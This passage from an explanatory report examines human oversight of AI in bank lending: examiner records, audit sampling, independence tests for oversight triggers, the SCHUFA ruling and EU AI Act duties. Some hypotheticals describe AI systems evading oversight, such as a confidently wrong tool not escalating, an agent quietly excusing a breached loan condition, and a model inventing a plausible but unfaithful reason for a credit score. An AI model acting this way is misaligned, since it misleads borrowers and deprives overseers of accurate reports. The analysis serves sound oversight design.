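Morrison Foerster reports that a bank's board and senior management may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, keep a complete inventory and require approval at important stages of a system's life. An examiner would then know whom to question, but being named wouldn't by itself make anyone personally liable, as the UK's duty of responsibility can. Less attention goes to whether suppliers might answer to examiners. Greenberg Traurig notes that outsourcing does not generally shift accountability away from the bank, even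 when the bank's software vendor relies on a model from another company with which the bank has no contract.

For auditability, Crowell & Moring points to records of approvals and interventions, and to logs that a bank can compare with what the system had permission to do. Steptoe adds test results, escalation and override procedures, and incident records. It also advises banks to consider whether they could identify affected customers and reconstruct an error. Morrison Foerster says prompts, outputs and logs are new data that need rules on access and retention. Storing Tidewell's full accounts in a tool's logs would help an examiner but would also give more people access to the owner's finances.

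The framework creates no legal requirements or supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown says it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Jones Day notes that examiners may still refer to the framework during examinations.

An examiner who objects to a bank's approvals therefore needs another basis for formal criticism. The usual tool is a *matter requiring attention*, a criticism that the bank has to address. According to Crowell & Moring, OCC and FDIC rules that took effect on 2 November 2026 require either an actual violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. One careless approval of Tidewell's loan would probably not meet that test, but several hundred might. This limit protects banks from examiners who treat an illustrative framework as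 a checklist. However, an examiner could also notice rubber-stamping early and have little power to stop it until the sums at risk were large.

### What an examiner might ask for

Suppose an examiner selects Tidewell's file in 2027 and asks how the bank knows that Haddad did more than click to approve it. The OCC has published no list of required records for this, but an examiner could reasonably request the following.

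| Record | What it could show | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| First AI draft and approved version | What Park and Haddad changed | An unchanged draft could be right or unread |
| Log of source pages opened | Whether anyone looked at note 9 | Someone can open a page without reading it |
| Questions to Tidewell, with its answers | Whether anyone looked beyond the draft | The tool may have suggested the questions |
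| Haddad's approvals that day | Whether he had time to think | A quiet day doesn't prove care |
| Memoranda he sent back, and what happened next | Whether colleagues respected his refusals | He may have received only good ones |
| The tool's approved purpose, version and activity log | Whether it did more than summarise | It shows nothing about Haddad |

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium website, similarly distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from showing what it looked like at a particular decision. In its example, a clinician overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the organisation should know what the clinician saw, including the confidence score and the context, and which model version produced the recommendation. Haddad's bank would need the same information for approvals, which leave less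 trace than overrides.

The best single record for Tidewell would be a short dated note, such as "Called the owner on 9 November about other income. Workshop sale, won't recur. Ratio recalculated at 1.06." Someone could fake this note, but they would first have to know about the workshop. Without knowing about it, they could still tick a box beside "I have reviewed the accounts" or, if the tool can write it, submit a paragraph of reasons.

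Records of individual loans still can't show whether the bank's reviewers do their job well. If Haddad changes almost nothing, the drafts may be excellent or he may not be reading them. To find out which, the bank could have someone outside the lending team check a random sample of approved files against the original accounts.

Suppose the bank approves 400 memoranda in a year, and its records show that reviewers corrected serious errors in 30 of them. The second reader checks 80 of the approved versions and finds serious errors in four, or 5%, which implies about 20 across all 400. The reviewers would then have caught 30 of about 50 memoranda with serious errors, or 60%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 85%. This estimate is imprecise but much more informative than 400 signatures, and the second reading would also show which errors the reviewers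 miss.

### Approving each output or answering for the process

Officials at the Bank of England and an international regulatory body doubt that checking individual outputs is an adequate control, according to the Risk.net article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want financial institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process in which they use generative AI, as they would have done before adopting it. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants had told the Bank in February that generative and agentic systems were straining traditional validation and control.

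At Tidewell's bank, one executive would then answer for how the tool treats one-off income in every memorandum. She would have to test the tool, set the reviewers' workload and act on the second reader's findings. She could fix the fault for all borrowers, while Haddad could at best fix it for Tidewell. The experiments on reviewers also support the officials' view, because people often miss errors they can spot only by applying a rule.

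The usual argument against relying on process responsibility alone is that someone still has to stop a bad loan before the bank pays it out. Whether a review is worth a person's time depends on the size of the loan. Suppose 5% of memoranda contain a serious error, a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, and each missed error adds a 10% chance of losing $600,000. Reviewing a memorandum then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1 × $600,000, or $1,800 on average, far more than two hours of Haddad's time would cost. For a credit card on which the bank might lose $2,000, the same calculation gives $6.

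Vendors have made a similar argument. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Pan wants banks to reserve human judgement for cases like rejected loans or large transfers to new recipients, and to gather evidence on whether each checkpoint catches anything. His company sells to firms automating their work, so he has an interest in fewer checkpoints, but he accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene.

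The two positions are closer for business loans than the argument suggests. Haddad's approval is worth keeping because each loan is large and he can refuse it. But the bank should not treat his approval as the main defence against a fault in the tool, or hold him responsible for a fault that only the executive could have found.

### When the system decides whom to alert

Banks can reduce the reviewing work by having a person look only at cases that the AI system flags. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a consultation report on sound practices for AI. It called for meaningful oversight by people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. In July the governance adviser Shankar S objected in *Response to Consultation* that in many of the report's examples, the system being overseen determines when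 a person gets involved. In one, a person steps in when the system gives its own output a low confidence score. In another, customer-service staff receive an alert only when software detects that a customer is frustrated.

He argues that such oversight fails when a bank most needs it, because "a system that is confidently wrong will not summon its own supervisor". The tool would probably have been confident about Tidewell, since it had read the $120,000 correctly. He proposes that firms ask whether three things are independent of the AI system: what triggers a person's involvement, the information that person receives, and their ability to interrupt or override. If any of the three isn't independent, the firm should treat the oversight arrangement as part of the system and compensate for it.

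His test gives different results for three ways of checking the bank's memoranda.

| Arrangement | Independent trigger | Independent information | Independent power to stop the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haddad approves every memorandum from the AI draft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Haddad sees only memoranda the tool marks as uncertain | No | No | Only for those he sees |
| A colleague rereads a random sample from the original accounts | Yes | Yes | No, if the bank has already lent the money |

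Ordinary approval therefore fails one part of the test even though a person sees every case. Making the information fully independent would mean reading all the accounts again, which would remove most of the time saved. Adding checks that don't use the AI system would take less time. US businesses generally report the sale of business property on a separate tax form, so a few lines of code could alert Haddad whenever that form is in the file. This would have caught the sale of Tidewell's workshop regardless of the tool's confidence score.

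Confidence scores can still be useful as an extra trigger for human review. In Choi and Xie's study, experienced accountants stepped in more often when the scores were low. Shankar S worries more broadly that many banks may rely on the same underlying model, so their alerts could all fail at once if that model became overconfident after an update. His paper promotes his own independence test, but the objection is a good one regardless.

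Singapore has gone further in addressing actions taken by AI systems. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, asks firms in its guidelines to match their controls to their risks and their use of AI. According to The Business Times, MAS's Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework adds more detailed guidance on how firms can authorise and record agents' actions and escalate them to a person.

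Suppose Tidewell's bank used an agent after making the loan to collect the company's quarterly accounts and check that it still met the loan's conditions. A bank following that approach might let the agent request missing accounts on its own authority, record each request, and require the agent to ask Park before excusing a late payment or a broken condition. Park would then know which actions she had authorised. It is harder to decide how the agent's authority should change if Tidewell loses its biggest customer. Pan writes in The Business Times that he asked a senior banker whether a bank could adjust an agent's authority as soon as circumstances changed. The banker called it a difficult question that needed more analysis.

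The bank should also record the cases the agent handled without asking anyone. If Tidewell's coverage ratio fell to 1.02 and the agent classed this as a seasonal dip, there would be no escalation record. Park would find out only if the log included the accounts the agent had read and the rule it had applied, and if someone at the bank were assigned to review it.

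## Credit scores in the European Union and when a human decision counts as human

Examiners may ask whether Samir Haddad really judged Tidewell's loan or only clicked "approve". Consumers in the European Union can ask a similar question about their own loans, because EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. A lender can try to avoid the restriction by having an employee make the final decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that this doesn't always work, because the credit score the employee relies on can itself be the decision.

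### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells businesses how likely people are to pay their debts. It scores people by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as those others have. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

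The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU. The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

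The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) applied the three conditions in that rule to the score itself:

1. *There must be a decision.* The Court read the word broadly enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. *It must be solely automated.* Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate someone's personal characteristics or circumstances.
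3. *It must have serious effects.* The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

A score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court refused to treat the score as a mere preparatory step because OQ would then have had no one to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain, since the lender made the final decision, and the lender generally couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

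Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, and doubted that the provision was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

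### Why a final click may not count

Suppose Katrin Vogel applies to her bank in Kassel for a €15,000 car loan. A credit agency scores her 87 out of 100, below the bank's guideline of 90. Jonas Lindner, a loan clerk, sees the score, clicks "refuse" and goes on to the next application. Lindner made the final decision, but the agency's score may still count as an automated decision if the bank's clerks nearly always refuse people who score below 90.

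Human review can still matter under the ruling. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only a piece of information at another. As a result, the agency's legal duties depend on how bank staff use the score, even though it may have no contact with them.

The refusal rate alone can't prove that the score decides the outcome. Lindner might refuse 98% of low-scoring applicants because he has read their files and agrees with the score. The bank could test this by asking other clerks to decide 200 low-scoring applications without seeing the scores. If they approve 60, and the clerks who saw the scores approved four of the same applications, the scores changed at least 56 decisions. If the score predicts repayment better than the clerks do, the bank has a good reason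 to rely on it, but it can't claim that the clerks decide.

SCHUFA's case involved three parties, but if Vogel's bank calculated the score itself, the question would be whether Lindner's part in the decision was enough to take it outside Article 22. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that human oversight must be meaningful, not a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Lindner would not meet this standard if he needed his manager's permission to lend to anyone scoring below 90 and never asked for it.

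### Explaining the score

A second case concerned how much a company must tell someone about an automated credit check. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal made little sense to her. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the CJEU what the agency should do in practice.

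The Court ruled, according to the CJEU's summary *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For Vogel, a useful explanation might be: "Your bank account is eight months old. If it were three years old, your score would be 93." If she had opened the account in 2011, she would see the mistake at once.

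SCHUFA refused to give OQ information, citing trade secrecy. An agency that makes this claim must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot bar access to trade secrets in every case.

The words "actually applied" matter if a lender uses a language model to write its explanations. The model could read Vogel's file and give a plausible reason for a low score, such as her recent change of address, even though the address had no effect on the score. That explanation would have the same fault as a source link that is supported but not faithful. The agency could avoid this by having ordinary code calculate how each piece of data affected the score and using the language model only to put the results into plain German.

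### The AI Act's duties from December 2027

The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that supply or use credit-scoring systems. It classifies as *high-risk* systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except systems used to detect financial fraud. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. The content of the duties has hardly changed. The five articles most relevant to Vogel's application are as follows.

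| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Supplier | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its life |
| 14 | Supplier | Design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 19 | Supplier | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Firm using the system | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
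| 86 | Firm using the system | Explain, on request, the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

Article 14 is unusual because it names automation bias. But it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, and the disclaimers in Bo's experiment suggest that awareness is a weak remedy. The ability to override the system is more useful, provided that the bank doesn't penalise clerks who use it. Article 14 also doesn't require a person to approve each credit score, so a lender could apparently comply with a human on the loop.

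Six months is a short time to keep logs about a loan. The lender asked about Anna Webb's salary fourteen months after her brokerage submitted the form. Banks must keep these logs with the other records that financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them longer. The logs might still not show who checked Vogel's score, because the Act's requirement that logs identify the people who verified the results applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database.

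Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR may not. If Lindner had studied Vogel's file and made up his own mind, the decision would not be solely automated, but Vogel could still ask what part the AI system had played. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It also depends on the system being classified as high-risk, so she presumably can't use it before December 2027.

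Article 86 still leaves a gap, because it applies to decisions taken by the firm that uses the AI system, and a credit agency may be the only user of its own scoring system. A bank that buys the score might argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to it. Vogel would then have to rely on the SCHUFA ruling and seek an explanation from the agency.

### Which systems are exempt

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it meets any of four conditions. The two that matter most for AI-prepared documents are that the system performs a narrow procedural task and that it only prepares for an assessment. The other two are that it improves work a person has already finished and that it detects departures from past decisions. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

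The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reported that the Commission planned to adopt one by the end of the year. Under the draft, suppliers assess for themselves whether the exemption applies. A supplier that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many suppliers expect.

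The Commission does not classify tools that help applicants complete a credit application as high-risk, so they don't need the exemption. Such a tool may even tell applicants how their answers affect the chance of approval, as long as it takes no part in the lender's assessment.

This makes sense for a tool that explains what "net income" means, but less so for one that enters the figures. Webb's system misread a payslip and raised the most she could borrow by £32,400. A similar system in Lisbon would apparently not be subject to logging or oversight duties under these articles, even though the lender would rely on its figures. The AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, whereas US examiners look more at the harm a system could do.

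Converting unstructured documents into structured data, as a form-filling tool does, is one of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task. But the Commission would assess linked tools together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A lender's product that reads payslips and passes the figures to its own scoring model would therefore probably be high-risk as a whole.

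The draft has no example of a system that writes credit summaries, but it has a similar one from healthcare. A tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler deciding on benefits is exempt, because it only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. By analogy, a tool that summarises Vogel's payslips and bank statements for Lindner should be exempt too.

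The wording of the summary could change that. "Net pay €2,900, rent €850, no other loans" repeats facts from the file. "Her income is stable and she can easily afford the loan" evaluates her economic situation, which is arguably profiling, and comes close to a recommendation. The European Commission says that a system producing a specific recommendation or evaluation can't count as preparatory. Language models often add such sentences without being asked, so the supplier would have to prevent them, not just describe the tool as a summariser.

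The healthcare example is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. The Commission insists that a supplier can't escape the high-risk category by requiring human involvement, yet the medical summary is exempt partly because a case handler must read the reports. Reviewers may well skip the originals, as people usually did in Kim's experiment. If the supplier's instructions tell Lindner to read the payslips, the exemption might hold even if he never does, because it depends on the use the supplier intends. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a supplier that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties. But Article 12 doesn't require exempt systems to keep logs, so there might be no evidence that clerks weren't reading the payslips.

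A system that scores a person's ability to repay is high-risk, and the exemption can't apply because this scoring is profiling. This is true whether the output is a number, a ranking or a label such as "low risk", and even if a clerk reviews every case.

The draft limits the high-risk category for scoring to essential services, which include ordinary loans, mortgages and phone contracts but not loans for holidays. If Vogel wanted to borrow €5,000 for a trip to Japan, a system meant only for such loans could score her without meeting the high-risk duties. The category also excludes systems that value collateral, so it would not cover the tool that overvalued Grace Adeyemi's house, even though a valuation can decide whether someone gets a mortgage. It also would not cover a system that assesses companies like Tidewell, even if the owner personally backs the loan.

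| System | Likely result under the draft | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in Vogel's form | Outside the high-risk category | Forming one system with the lender's scoring model |
| Summarises her file for Lindner | Exempt | Judging her finances or recommending a decision |
| Scores her | High-risk | A main purpose of detecting fraud, or use only for non-essential credit |

Under the Act, a bank also takes on the supplier's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If Lindner's bank told its clerks to ask the summary tool whether to lend, the bank could become responsible for the design, testing and logging of a system it didn't build. The original supplier might share the blame if its advertising had encouraged this use. The European Commission says that a supplier can't rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if the rest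 of its material promotes them.

### Asking for a person

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers request human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. This right doesn't depend on how much the clerk contributed. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their point of view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

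Because the directive uses the word "involves", Vogel only needs to show that the bank processed her data automatically as part of the assessment, which it could hardly deny. Under Article 22, she might have to argue about whether Lindner's click was a real decision. Directives take effect through national laws, so she would rely on the German legislation that implements this one.

Reviewing applications only on request takes lenders much less time than reviewing every one. A bank that refused 1,000 applications a month and spent an hour reviewing each would need 1,000 hours. If 5% of the applicants asked for a review, it would need 50 hours. The reviewer would also have Vogel's own account of her finances, which Lindner lacked.

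But only people who know something is wrong will ask for a review. Webb's error at first let her borrow more than the lender's rules allowed, so she had no reason to complain. Borrowers who are used to rejection may also accept a wrong refusal without question. The directive doesn't say whether the reviewer has to be someone new or may see the original score. A bank that gave Vogel's file back to Lindner with the 87 still on the screen would probably refuse her again.

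### Checks at several points

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes rules for banks in the EU. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reports that Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, wants people to check the results at numerous points when banks use AI for credit assessments, not just at the end of a long chain of AI processes. Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that banks can already automate customer identity checks and fraud detection to a high degree, but need to keep at least a minimum level of human-on-the-loop oversight. These were remarks in an interview, not formal guidance.

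Suppose Vogel's bank uses one tool to read her documents, a second to score her and a third to write the summary. She took two weeks of unpaid leave in October, so her latest payslip shows €1,450 instead of the usual €2,900. The first tool enters €1,450 as her monthly pay. The second gives her a low score, and the third writes that her income is too low for the loan. Lindner sees a score and a summary that agree, with no sign that both depend on the same wrong figure.

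A check straight after the first step would be easier, because a clerk would only have to compare one number with the previous two payslips. Adding two such checks of two minutes each to 24,000 applications a year would take the bank 1,600 hours, or roughly one full-time job. That time is well spent if the clerks look properly, but people may start clicking through short, repetitive checks without looking.

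Banks will also need staff to do the checking. The Business Times article on the EBA's warning also reports that Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030 as it adopts AI, and that HSBC is considering cutting around 20,000 jobs. Merkeviciute also said that more complex models need more human controls, so that the bank can explain outcomes to its regulator. A bank that replaced its clerks with a more complex chain of tools would therefore need more people for checking while its staff was shrinking.

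Early checks don't replace a real human decision at the end. If a clerk corrected Vogel's pay to €2,900 and her score rose to 88, Lindner might still refuse her because the score was below 90. The score would be based on accurate data, but under the SCHUFA ruling it could still count as the decision.
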